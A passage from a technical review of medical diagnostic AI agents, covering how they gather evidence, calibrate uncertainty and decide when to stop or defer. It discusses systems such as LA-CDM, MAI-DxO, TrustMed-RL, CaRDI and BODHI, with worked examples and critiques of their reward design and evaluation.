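MIMIC-CDM contains only the tests that doctors ordered. When LA-CDM requests a test that is missing from a patient's record, it is told the test is unavailable and has to choose something else. It can therefore learn to skip tests that doctors ordered unnecessarily, but it can't learn the benefit of a test they should have ordered and didn't. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as improving efficiency within existing practice instead of discovering new strategies.

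The missing tests can also give away the answer. Suppose doctors ordered an ultrasound for 90% of patients with cholecystitis and 40% of those with appendicitis. If a patient is equally likely to have either disease, learning that no ultrasound is available lowers the probability of cholecystitis from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 14\%.$$

In medical records, doctors may have ordered an ultrasound because they suspected the disease, so an agent can learn something from the order without seeing the result. In a working hospital, the agent could order the ultrasound for anyone, and the clue would disappear. An agent trained on records might rely on such clues and become less accurate in practice, with no sign of the problem in its evaluation scores.

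Doctors' choices about whom to test also distort how useful a test appears. Suppose doctors order a scan only for patients with suspicious symptoms, and it finds disease in half of them. It might find disease in only 5% of other patients, but the records contain no scans of those patients, so an agent could learn that the scan is usually informative and order it far too often.

LA-CDM's average cost of $1,296 may also understate what the same policy would cost with real patients. The penalty covers only the tests that were performed, so a request for a missing test appears to cost nothing. In a hospital, staff would carry out that test and bill for it.

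Keeping only complete records prevents an agent from using missing tests as a clue, but it can create a different bias because patients with a full set of results may differ from those who had only a few tests. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues took this approach with their kidney dataset. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest simulating the missing results instead. The agent could then explore tests that doctors had not tried, but it would also learn the simulator's mistakes.

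### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. The agent starts with a short summary and has to request everything else from a second model that has the full case. If the agent requests a test that isn't in the published case, the second model simulates a result consistent with the rest of the case, so that a missing result doesn't give the agent a clue.

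MAI-DxO instructs an existing LLM to act as a panel of doctors. One member keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another proposes tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for errors. After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis if it is certain enough. The stopping rule therefore relies on the LLM's own judgement of certainty, which may be poorly calibrated.

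With OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for practising physicians. Its tests cost about 20% less than the physicians' and 70% less than those o3 ordered on its own. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%. The saving relative to o3 alone is probably the most useful finding because it suggests that an LLM can order far fewer tests without new training. The comparison with physicians is less fair because the physicians could not look anything up or consult a colleague. The cases also all involved unusual illnesses, so they can't show how many needless tests the system would order for patients with common ones.

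### Rewarding an agent for gathering evidence

An agent can also stop too early and still reach the right diagnosis, by luck or by recognising a familiar pattern. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discourages this by tying the reward for a correct diagnosis to the evidence gathered. Its agent is an 8-billion-parameter model that can read images and was trained on published cases of rare diseases. The agent can question a simulated patient, choose among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consult eight specialist departments and search the medical literature.

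A case ends when the agent gives a diagnosis, defers to a human or reaches a limit. In the final stage of training and in the tests, the limits are ten questions, 20 work-up turns and three literature searches, which also count as work-up turns. No confidence threshold determines when to stop. The reward for a correct diagnosis is

$$R = 0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c},$$

where $c$ is the share of the case's image-based records for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. Unlike LA-CDM, the agent pays nothing for tests.

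The table shows the results on 2,500 cases. The third column counts only correct diagnoses for which the agent had obtained at least half of the available test findings.

| Model | Correct | Correct with at least half the findings | Average share of findings obtained | Average work-up turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3% | 6.6% | 30.8% | 5.6 |
| After imitating larger models | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% | 10.2 |
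| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% | 12.8 |

Reinforcement learning made the agent more accurate and more thorough, but its average of 17.8 turns out of the 20 allowed suggests that it did not learn when to stop. Compared with the version trained only by imitation, it took 7.6 more work-up turns per case, yet only 0.8 more of its actions revealed anything new. At most three turns per case can be literature searches, so many of the other extra turns were probably unproductive. GPT-5 was much more accurate with five fewer turns. An agent rewarded for reports and not penalized for tests could be expensive in a hospital, and the extra tests would harm some patients.

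The reward also gives the agent little reason to be careful about its final answer. After any work-up, a wrong diagnosis normally scores 0, while deferring on an ordinary case scores −0.05, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than deferring. Deferral earns a positive reward only for cases that smaller and larger versions of the untrained model had repeatedly failed to solve, and this reward rises from 0.15 to 0.45 during training.

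Suppose the agent has obtained every report and its best diagnosis has a 10% chance of being right, so the expected reward for giving it is 0.10. If $u$ is the probability that the case is one of the unsolved ones, deferring has an expected reward of

$$0.45u - 0.05(1-u) = 0.5u - 0.05,$$

which is higher than 0.10 only when $u$ is above 30%. At a lower $u$, the agent should give a diagnosis that it expects to be wrong nine times out of ten. The harm of the error never enters the calculation. A designer could correct this by giving wrong diagnoses a penalty that matches their severity, as an action threshold does.

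Zhan and colleagues asked two senior physicians to review 200 cases in which automatic scoring had accepted the agent's diagnosis. The physicians gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis. This is encouraging, but because the review included only accepted diagnoses, it can't show whether the agent's wrong diagnoses also seem well supported, which would make them harder for a clinician to catch.

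*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the process differently, using a second model to score every turn on eight qualities, including safety, information gathering and humility. Unsafe advice receives −1, whatever the other scores. The agent only talks to the patient, and as in TrustMed-RL, the consultation ends with a diagnosis or at a fixed limit, not at a chosen level of confidence. Rewarding each turn makes it easier to identify a bad question, but the agent could gain by prolonging the consultation if ordinary turns receive positive scores that add up.

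TrustMed-RL's agent did not get better at spotting bad evidence when it investigated more. In some cases, Zhan and colleagues replaced an image with one of the wrong body part. The agent noticed 73.3% of these swaps after imitation training but only 52.6% after reinforcement learning. The two versions did not encounter exactly the same images, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, an agent that orders more scans and checks them less carefully may become more confident for the wrong reasons.

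## What happens when belief, calibration and planning are combined in one agent?

CaRDI, the agent in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, combines a Bayesian belief, a correction for overconfidence and a planner that weighs the harm of each possible mistake. It interviews a patient and, after each answer, compares the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from asking another question. When it stops, it gives a leading diagnosis and a list of other diseases to consider. It cannot order tests, start treatment or escalate.

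### Two beliefs about the same patient

CaRDI learned about diseases from DDXPlus, a collection of about 1.3 million artificial patients. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) generated the patients from a knowledge base that draws on more than 20,000 medical papers. Each patient has one of 49 diseases related to cough, sore throat or breathing problems, and some of 223 possible findings. A commercial diagnostic program then gave each patient a differential diagnosis, which is a weighted list of the diseases a doctor should consider.

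The true disease isn't always high on that list. One 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung has chest pain that gets worse when she exerts herself. The collapsed lung has a weight of only 6% in her differential, which starts with unstable angina (26%), stable angina (20%) and a possible heart attack (16%). A doctor would want to rule out these three heart conditions even though none of them is the cause.

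CaRDI therefore keeps two beliefs. The diagnostic belief estimates which disease the patient has, and the safety belief estimates how much weight each disease deserves in the differential. Both use probability tables built from the same 100,000 training patients. The woman counts as one patient with a collapsed lung for the diagnostic belief, but for the safety belief she counts as 0.06 of a patient with a collapsed lung, 0.26 of a patient with unstable angina, and so on. CaRDI updates both beliefs with Bayes' rule after each answer, assuming that findings are independent given the disease.

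An LLM contributes very little. It scores the 49 disease names once, before the first question, and its scores have a weight of 0.02 in the starting diagnostic belief. If the LLM scores one disease as 100 times as likely as another, this raises the odds of the first relative to the second by only 10% ($100^{0.02} = 1.10$).

### The loss from stopping

CaRDI's list contains the leading diagnosis and every disease whose safety belief is above a cut-off. After an interview, the loss is

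$$L = 0.5 \times [\text{leading diagnosis wrong}] + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{weight of diseases missing from the list}}{\text{weight of all diseases in the differential}},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right, and severe diseases count double in the fraction. The agent doesn't know the true disease or the differential during the interview, so it estimates the loss from its beliefs:

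$$R = 0.5\,\big(1 - b^D(\hat y)\big) + 0.5\,\frac{\sum_{y \notin \Gamma} \kappa(y)\, b^S(y)}{\sum_y \kappa(y)\, b^S(y)}.$$

Here $b^D$ is the diagnostic belief, $b^S$ the safety belief, $\hat y$ the leading diagnosis, $\Gamma$ the list, and $\kappa$ the severity weight, which is 2 for severe diseases and 1 for others.

This loss accounts for harm more than entropy does, but it is still crude. Severity affects only how the list is scored, so a wrong leading diagnosis adds 0.5 to the loss whether the true disease is a heart attack or a cold. There is no penalty for adding an unnecessary disease to the list, although in practice it could lead to needless tests.

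The estimate $R$ can also be too low, because the beliefs may be overconfident. CaRDI corrects it with split conformal prediction, applied to the loss instead of to a set of diagnoses. The designers ran interviews with random questions on 441 held-out patients and recorded the actual loss minus $R$ at each turn. To cover 90% of patients, they used the 398th smallest difference ($\lceil 442 \times 0.9 \rceil = 398$) as the correction for that turn. The upper bound $U$ on the loss is $R$ plus this correction, or $R$ alone if the correction is negative.

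CaRDI chooses its next step with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the interview, concentrates on the most promising ones, and looks two questions ahead. At each point, the agent can commit, with a penalty of $U$, or ask another question, with a penalty of 0.02. Since the penalty for a wrong leading diagnosis is 0.5, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct one by more than 4 percentage points, or if it improves the list by an equivalent amount.

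### One patient, two questions

Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the only possible diseases are acid reflux, a strained muscle and a heart attack. Only the heart attack is severe. To keep the calculation short, the agent looks one question ahead and uses the same likelihoods for both beliefs. At every turn, the correction is 0.10 and the cut-off for the list is 0.20.

The diagnostic belief starts at 0.60 for reflux, 0.30 for a strained muscle and 0.10 for a heart attack. The safety belief starts at 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, so the heart attack is not on the list. The bound on the loss from committing is

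$$U = 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times \frac{2 \times 0.15}{0.50 + 0.35 + 2 \times 0.15} + 0.10 = 0.43.$$

The agent can ask three questions. For each question, the table lists the chance of a "yes" given each disease, the expected fall in the entropy of the diagnostic belief, and the sum of the expected bound after the answer and the cost of asking.

| Question | Reflux | Strained muscle | Heart attack | Fall in entropy (bits) | Expected bound plus cost |
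|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pain worse on exertion? | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Does it spread to the arm? | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Does it burn after meals? | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

An agent that minimised entropy would ask about meals. A "yes" would raise the belief in reflux to 80% but leave heart attack off the list with a safety belief of 8%. CaRDI asks about exertion instead. A "yes" would put heart attack on the list, and a "no" would make it much safer to leave off.

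| Stage | Reflux | Strained muscle | Heart attack | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Pain is worse on exertion | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pain spreads to the arm | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.20 |

Each cell shows the diagnostic belief followed by the safety belief. The patient answers "yes", so heart attack becomes the leading diagnosis, and all three diseases are on the list. Committing now would give a loss of 0.40. Asking about the arm has an expected loss of 0.35 and asking about meals 0.37, so the agent asks about the arm. After another "yes", the bound on the loss from committing falls to 0.20. Asking about meals couldn't change the leading diagnosis and would raise the expected loss to 0.22, so the agent commits to a diagnosis of heart attack.

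### Results on DDXPlus

*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* tested CaRDI on 490 DDXPlus patients. The agent started with the patient's age, sex and one positive finding, and could ask up to ten questions. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1, an LLM with 8 billion parameters. BED-LLM, the most accurate of the other methods, asks the question with the highest expected information gain and stops when only one disease remains.

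| Method | Accuracy | Questions | Severe diseases misdiagnosed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 33.1% | 0 | 67.0% | 0.538 |
| ACTMED | 84.9% | 6.2 | 20.9% | 0.397 |
| BED-LLM | 87.4% | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0.442 |
| CaRDI | 96.4% | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.059 |

The 9-point gain in accuracy over BED-LLM is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.3 to 11.8 points. The result for severe diseases is less certain because it comes from only 115 patients. BED-LLM misdiagnosed ten of them and CaRDI about four.

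The difference in average loss is misleading. CaRDI's lists contain 15.2 diseases on average, almost a third of all the diseases in the dataset, and ACTMED's contain 3.8. The loss rewards long lists, and CaRDI was the only method designed to minimise it. When both methods could list only three diseases, CaRDI's loss was about 13% lower than ACTMED's, because its leading diagnosis was more often right.

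Even with such long lists, CaRDI omitted at least one of the differential's severe diseases in 29.9% of cases. Some of these omissions may matter little, since the differential includes diseases with a weight of just over 1%. The safety belief does improve short lists. With five diseases per list, it reduced the weighted share of the differential that was missing to 40%, from 59% for a list based on the diagnostic belief with severe diseases counted double.

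### Which part makes the difference?

The paper also reports tests of versions of CaRDI, each with one part removed. The last column shows how often the actual loss was higher than the agent's estimate when it stopped.

| Version | Accuracy | Questions | Severe disease omitted | Average loss | Loss above estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CaRDI | 96.4% | 3.6 | 29.9% | 0.059 | 6.9% |
| No safety belief | 95.4% | 3.4 | 49.4% | 0.177 | 36.8% |
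| Planning by entropy | 96.6% | 4.0 | 39.0% | 0.075 | 9.3% |
| No conformal correction | 96.1% | 3.3 | 36.0% | 0.073 | 37.4% |
| No joint planning of asking and stopping | 95.9% | 3.6 | 33.9% | 0.069 | 7.1% |

Accuracy hardly changes, so none of these parts can explain the 9-point gain over BED-LLM. With CaRDI's belief, even planning by entropy reached 96.6% accuracy after about as many questions as BED-LLM asked. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the probability tables that every version shares. The LLM contributes very little, which is probably why accuracy was also 96–97% with two other LLMs.

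The safety belief has the largest effect on the loss, which triples without it. This is a real benefit if the differentials are good, but the safety belief was trained on differentials produced by the same program that supplies the test's correct answers.

The conformal correction reduces the share of cases in which the loss exceeds the estimate from 37.4% to 6.9%. Some reduction was inevitable, because a margin makes any estimate harder to exceed. A bound of 1 would never be exceeded, and the paper does not report how large CaRDI's bounds were. The agent's behavior is better evidence that the correction helps, because without it the agent stopped earlier and omitted severe diseases in 36.0% of cases.

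In a replay of 205 decisions, removing the correction changed 17 when the computer calculated the best action exactly, but 100 when it used the normal tree search. Many of the available actions may have been almost equally good, so that small changes in the estimates changed which one the search chose.

Planning by loss instead of entropy reduced severe omissions from 39.0% to 29.9%. In a test that isolated the choice of question, each planner asked one question of each of 980 other patients. The planners chose different questions in 61% of cases. Accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher with the loss-based planner's question, although average entropy afterward was almost the same for both planners. The gain was 6.8 points for the patients with the highest initial uncertainty, 1.5 for those with the lowest, and only 0.3 for those in between. Over a full interview, the entropy-based planner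 caught up in accuracy by asking slightly more questions.

Counting severe diseases double had little effect. CaRDI omitted a severe disease in 29.9% of cases with double weighting and 30.7% with equal weighting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger weight might have more effect, since the worse mistake in the earlier chest-pain example was 99 times as harmful as the other.

### Would it work with real patients?

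DDXPlus suits CaRDI unusually well because its patients nearly satisfy the independence assumption behind CaRDI's belief updates. Fansi Tchango and colleagues fixed each patient's disease, age and sex, then drew most findings independently. In real patients, related findings often occur together, so CaRDI would count some evidence twice. Testing on DDXPlus can't expose this error because the test patients come from the same generator as the training patients.

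The disease frequencies are also artificial. To keep a few common diseases from dominating the dataset, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised every rate below 10% to 10% and lowered every rate above 100% to 100% (a rate can exceed 100% if people catch a disease more than once a year). A disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people therefore has the same rate as one that affects 1 in 10, so CaRDI would need different prior probabilities in a clinic. The dataset also excludes patients whose true disease was missing from the commercial program's differential, who may be the hardest to diagnose.

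High accuracy on DDXPlus isn't unusual. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) tested BED, an older program without an LLM that chooses questions by expected information gain and diagnoses with Bayes' rule. BED reached 99.5% after 5.5 questions. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), general LLMs scored between 81% and 95% on DDXPlus. Both experiments were set up differently from CaRDI's, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that CaRDI's 96.4% is weak evidence of how it would cope with harder cases.

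A similar system was much less accurate on real patients than on simulated ones. In *BSODA*, He, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a program to diagnose rare diseases on artificial patients generated from a medical database. It identified the right disease for 76% of artificial patients in a task with 500 diseases. A version trained on artificial patients was right in only 34% of 83 real cases, even though those cases covered just 37 diseases. He, Huang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to differences between the symptoms in the database and those in real records.

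CaRDI's other test used MediQ, a set of four-option medical questions in which the agent has to ask for missing facts about a patient. MediQ has no disease tables, so the LLM calculates a probability for each option after every reply. In one case, the agent had to choose the next step for a man who had had severe abdominal pain for four hours. It asked for more imaging, learned that a CT scan showed dilated bile and pancreatic ducts, raised the probability of the correct procedure from 20% to 94%, and committed to it. An agent that minimised entropy asked four questions in the same case and chose the wrong procedure.

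On MediQ, CaRDI was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best of the other methods that had to ask for facts. Each asked roughly six questions. This 3.4-point gain is probably a better guide to how much planning adds when an agent has to rely on an LLM's probabilities. The loss in this test counted every wrong answer equally, so the result doesn't show how well CaRDI handles severe diseases.

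### Does the bound hold when the agent chooses when to stop?

A proof shows that the loss stays below CaRDI's bound for at least 90% of patients at any turn fixed in advance, such as after the third question. But CaRDI chooses when to stop, and it tends to do so when the bound is low. If the bound is sometimes low by mistake, the agent may stop at those moments.

Suppose the bound fails for 10 of 100 patients after the second question and for a different 10 after the third, so it meets the 90% target both times. Suppose also that the agent commits for 30 patients after the second question, including the first 10 failures, and for another 30 after the third, including the other 10. Even if the bound holds for everyone else, the loss exceeds it for 20 of the 100 patients, twice the 10% failure rate that the target allows.

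CaRDI's choice of questions may also violate the proof's requirement that a new patient's error come from the same distribution as the calibration errors. The designers calculated the corrections from interviews with random questions, but CaRDI selects its questions. After three selected questions, its beliefs may be much more concentrated than after three random ones, and its errors may be different.

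The paper's appendix on calibration proves the guarantee only for a fixed turn. For the turns where the agent stops, it cites a measured result, in which the loss exceeded the bound in 6.9% of cases, below the 10% target. The paper acknowledges that errors can differ between random and selected questions. The measured result is reassuring for patients like those in DDXPlus, but it isn't a guarantee, and the rate could be higher in another population.

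One possible fix is to divide the allowed 10% error equally among the 11 points at which the agent can stop, from before the first question to after the tenth. Each point would be allowed an error rate of 0.9%, so the probability of a failure at any of them would be at most 10%. With 441 calibration patients, the correction would be the 438th difference instead of the 398th, and the bound could become too high to be useful. This change also would not solve the problem of the random questions.

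Calibrating on complete interviews would be simpler. The designers could freeze the agent, let it interview new patients, and record how far the loss exceeded $R$ when it stopped. The usual conformal calculation would then give a bound that holds for 90% of similar patients, because the calibration interviews would use the same questions and stopping rule as the real ones. The agent could report this bound but couldn't use it to plan, because doing so would change when it stopped.

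### Learning a policy from a disease model

CaRDI plans afresh for each patient instead of learning a policy. This is practical on DDXPlus because each simulated answer requires only a short calculation. Planning afresh also makes the losses easier to change. For example, a hospital could give severe diseases ten times the weight of others and only have to recalculate the corrections. A learned policy needs little computation during the interview, but it has to be retrained when the losses change.

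*A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for a Rare Disease Diagnostic Task* (Besson, Allassonnière and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that suggests what an obstetrician should look for next during a fetal ultrasound. Its policy was trained on a probabilistic model of 81 rare diseases and 220 symptoms, with probabilities that physicians at a Paris hospital took from the medical literature. The agent loses one point for every question, and a case ends when the entropy of its belief falls below a fixed limit, so it learns to become nearly certain in as few questions as possible.

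A neural network trained on the whole task at once hardly improved and needed 117 questions per case. Besson and colleagues instead divided the task by the first symptom found, solved the smaller tasks first, and used those solutions to help train the policies for larger ones. The final policy needed 40 questions on average, compared with 89 for a standard decision tree that looks only one question ahead. Planning can therefore save many questions in cases that require a lot of them.

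The simulation doesn't show that the diagnoses would be right, because the simulated patients came from the same model as the agent's belief. Besson and colleagues set the entropy limit at $10^{-6}$. To reach that limit with two diseases left, the less likely one must have a probability of about 1 in 20 million, and no probabilities taken from the literature on rare diseases can be that accurate. They chose near certainty because one more look with the scanner is a small burden compared with a misdiagnosis. The physician can also confirm the result with another test, such as amniocentesis, which examines the fluid around the fetus.

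CASANDE, the main agent in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems*, replaces the disease model with a neural network that predicts the differential diagnosis after each answer. Reinforcement learning trains the part that chooses the questions. It gives separate rewards for questions that change this prediction a lot early in the interview, bring it closer to the correct differential later, or help rule out severe diseases.

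On DDXPlus, CASANDE asked 19.7 questions on average and scored 73.9% for correctly including and excluding severe diseases. It scored 73.6% without any of the extra rewards for its questions, but 10.6% when Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained it to predict only the true disease instead of the whole differential. As with CaRDI's safety belief, the agent's prediction target affected its performance far more than the rewards for its questions did.

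BSODA chooses each question by expected information gain rather than reinforcement learning. To decide whether to stop, it fills in the unknown symptoms at random many times. It commits to the leading disease if that disease's average probability across these runs is more than three standard deviations above every other disease's average. This rule accounts for uncertainty from missing findings, but not for errors in the model.

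More recent agents use LLMs and include some form of calibration or escalation. LA-CDM, from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, tracks only one leading disease at a time, and the policy trained by Zhan and colleagues does not use an explicit probability for each disease. *MedClarify* (2026) updates its belief with Bayes' rule and chooses questions by information gain. It was better calibrated than a simpler agent that also asked several questions.

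*MedTRACE* (2026) adds the escalation that CaRDI lacks. It calculates its confidence from the probability of the leading diagnosis, the amount of evidence gathered, how strongly that evidence supports the diagnosis, and how much of it conflicts. It refers the case to a human if its confidence is too low, the conflict is too great, or it runs out of turns. The thresholds are the same for every disease, however dangerous.

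| System | Belief | Calibration | How it chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besson and colleagues | Probabilities from a disease model | None | Policy from reinforcement learning |
| BSODA | Neural networks | None | Expected information gain |
| CASANDE | Neural network | None | Policy from reinforcement learning |
| LA-CDM | One disease and a confidence | Reward for honest confidence | Policy from reinforcement learning |
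| *MedClarify* | Probabilities updated with Bayes' rule | Compared with accuracy | Expected information gain |
| *MedTRACE* | Probability for each diagnosis | Adjusted confidence score | Model trained on complete cases |
| CaRDI | Two Bayesian beliefs | Conformal bound on the loss | Tree search |

Calibrating on complete interviews would work for any of these agents, because it requires only a frozen agent and new patients with known outcomes. A hospital would have to repeat the calibration whenever retraining changed the policy, since the new policy would ask different questions and stop at different times.

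## Does a warning of uncertainty change what agents and clinicians do?

An uncertainty estimate prevents a mistake only if an agent or clinician acts on it. CaRDI's planner does so automatically, but it is unclear whether LA-CDM's decision agent uses the confidence it receives. When a system passes its estimate to a language model or a clinician, the recipient may ignore it or give it too much weight.

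### When should an agent hand over a case?

The simplest link between uncertainty and action is a fixed rejection rule. The version in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* uses the entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities $p$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} \text{predict} & \text{if } H(p) \le \tau, \\ \text{defer to a clinician} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

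An agent that follows this rule can't overlook its own uncertainty, but like any fixed confidence cut-off, the rule doesn't account for harm. It treats a 5% and a 95% risk of a heart attack the same, because both have an entropy of 0.29 bits.

The rule also ignores whether the clinician would do any better. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely the clinician is to be right about the same patient. The designer trains the system on past cases that include both the true diagnosis and a clinician's own diagnosis. If all mistakes are equally harmful and a review costs a fraction $c$ of a mistake, the system should defer when

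$$P(\text{clinician right} \mid x) - P(\text{agent right} \mid x) > c.$$

Suppose clinicians have time to review 100 of these 200 doubtful cases.

| Patients | Cases | Agent right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible early appendicitis, normal scan | 100 | 60% | 62% |
| Pregnant patients | 100 | 70% | 90% |

A fixed rule escalates the possible appendicitis cases, where the agent's confidence is lowest. This gives $62 + 70 = 132$ correct diagnoses, only two more than if the agent had decided every case. A system that had learned to defer would escalate the pregnant patients instead and reach $60 + 90 = 150$ with the same number of reviews. Following Blattmann and colleagues' advice to review cases with high epistemic uncertainty would probably also mean escalating the pregnant patients.

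When some mistakes are more harmful than others, the system should compare the expected loss from its own decision with the expected loss from the clinician's, plus the cost of the review. The difficult part of either version is getting enough diagnoses that clinicians made without the agent's help for each kind of patient. A single estimate for "the clinician" also averages over specialists and first-year residents, so which cases are best to escalate may depend on who is on duty.

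### The Aachen experiment

In July 2026, Hauke and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent acts on the uncertainty of an image classifier. The classifier checks chest X-rays for eight findings: an enlarged heart, congestion in the lungs, and fluid, opacities and collapsed lung tissue on each side. They trained it on 137,593 X-rays and measured its uncertainty as the spread of its predictions across 30 runs with Monte Carlo dropout.

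They first checked that this spread behaved like epistemic uncertainty, which should fall with more data. They trained ten versions of the classifier on sets ranging from about 138 X-rays to the full set, and the spread did fall as the sets grew. It also rose when a version began to overfit, fitting its training images more closely while doing worse on new ones. That version's predictions could stay close to 0 or 1 throughout, so they did not reveal the overfitting.

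The main experiment used 500 X-rays drawn at random from patients new to the classifier. GPT-5.1 wrote a realistic request note for each case, and an agent based on the same model then considered the eight findings one by one. For each finding, the agent could accept the classifier's prediction or escalate by ordering a confirming step, such as a second reading by a radiologist, an ultrasound or a CT scan. The agent received each case four times, with the same instructions but different information about the classifier's output.

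| | Raw numbers | Binary flag |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Probability of each finding | "Elevated risk" or "normal", based on the probability |
| Prediction and uncertainty | Probability and spread, with reference values for the spread | "Elevated risk" or "normal", based on both |

Hauke and colleagues produced the flag by fitting a simple statistical model to 34,860 other X-rays to predict when the classifier would be wrong. The flag read "elevated risk" when the predicted chance of an error passed the cut-off that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

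The next table shows what the agent did when given the uncertainty in either form. A finding counts as unreliable if its spread was above the median, and a confident misdiagnosis is a call the agent committed to that contradicted the radiologist's label.

| Result with uncertainty included | Raw numbers | Binary flag |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that the agent escalated | 63% | 79% |
| Unreliable findings that the agent escalated | 66% | 84% |
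| Confident misdiagnoses among unreliable findings | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The gain of 16 percentage points in catching errors has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 18, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's behavior on reliable findings hardly changed.

### How much did the uncertainty contribute?

Most of the improvement came from the flag rather than the uncertainty. When Hauke and colleagues based the flag on the prediction alone, the agent still caught 11 percentage points more errors than it did with the raw prediction. Adding the spread to the prediction raised the AUC for detecting the classifier's errors only from 0.74 to 0.77.

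Part of the fall in confident misdiagnoses came from escalating more often. If the percentages in the table are shares of all unreliable findings, as they appear to be, the agent with raw numbers committed to 34 of every 100 and was wrong about 8.5 of them. If it had escalated another 18 of those 34 at random, the wrong calls would have fallen to $8.5 \times 16/34 = 4.0$. With the flag, they fell to 2.7, so better selection accounts for roughly 1.3 points of the 5.8-point drop. At these rates, the agent ordered about three extra confirming steps for each confident misdiagnosis it avoided. It was still wrong about one in six of the unreliable findings it committed to.

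Hauke and colleagues conclude that the agent had the necessary information in both forms but failed to interpret the raw numbers. This seems only partly right, because the flag also drew on a statistical model that had learned from 34,860 labelled X-rays how often a given probability and spread go with an error. The agent with raw numbers had only a few reference values for the spread. A fairer comparison would include a fifth condition, in which the agent received the calculated probability of an error, such as 30%. If it did as well with that number as with the flag, the benefit would come from the calculation, not the binary format.

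A flag discards the probability of error, which an agent needs to set a threshold for action. A cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity flags roughly the findings whose risk of error is above average. If the classifier were wrong about 10% of findings, using this cut-off would amount to treating a missed error as nine times as harmful as a needless check, however dangerous the finding. If the agent had the probability of error, it could demand more certainty for some findings than for others.

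The experiment also doesn't show that the agent used any judgement. Its results with the flag lay on the classifier's error-detection curve, so a program that escalated every flagged finding should have done about as well. An agent would be more useful if it could overrule the flag based on the patient's history.

Some of the classifier's errors may not have been real. The labels counted even a borderline finding as present, so the classifier was marked wrong when it called a doubtful shadow absent. GPT-5.1 also had access to the radiologist's grades when it wrote the request notes. It was told to leave out imaging findings, but the notes could still have contained hints of them. These flaws should be common to all four conditions, so they affect the absolute figures more than the comparison. All the X-rays came from one hospital, and no clinician took part, even to resolve the escalated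 cases.

### Can instructions make a model cautious?

BODHI relies on instructions to the LLM, so it needs no flag or separate uncertainty model. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordoñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) set out the idea, proposing curiosity and humility as design goals for medical AI. *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) then tested it.

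BODHI runs the model twice. As The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes, the model first classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, drafts one or two questions and notes any danger signs. It then writes its reply with this analysis in front of it. A grid, the "Virtue Activation Matrix", sets the tone of the reply. Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the research group's own page, gives the four options:

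| | Routine case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert |

Arslan and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models five times each on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations in which replies gain or lose points based on physician-written criteria.

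| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | With BODHI | GPT-4o-mini | With BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Replies with a clarifying question | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |

Communication quality fell by about 12 percentage points for both models. The researchers attribute this to replies that hedge and ask questions, and suspect that the benchmark penalises safer behavior.

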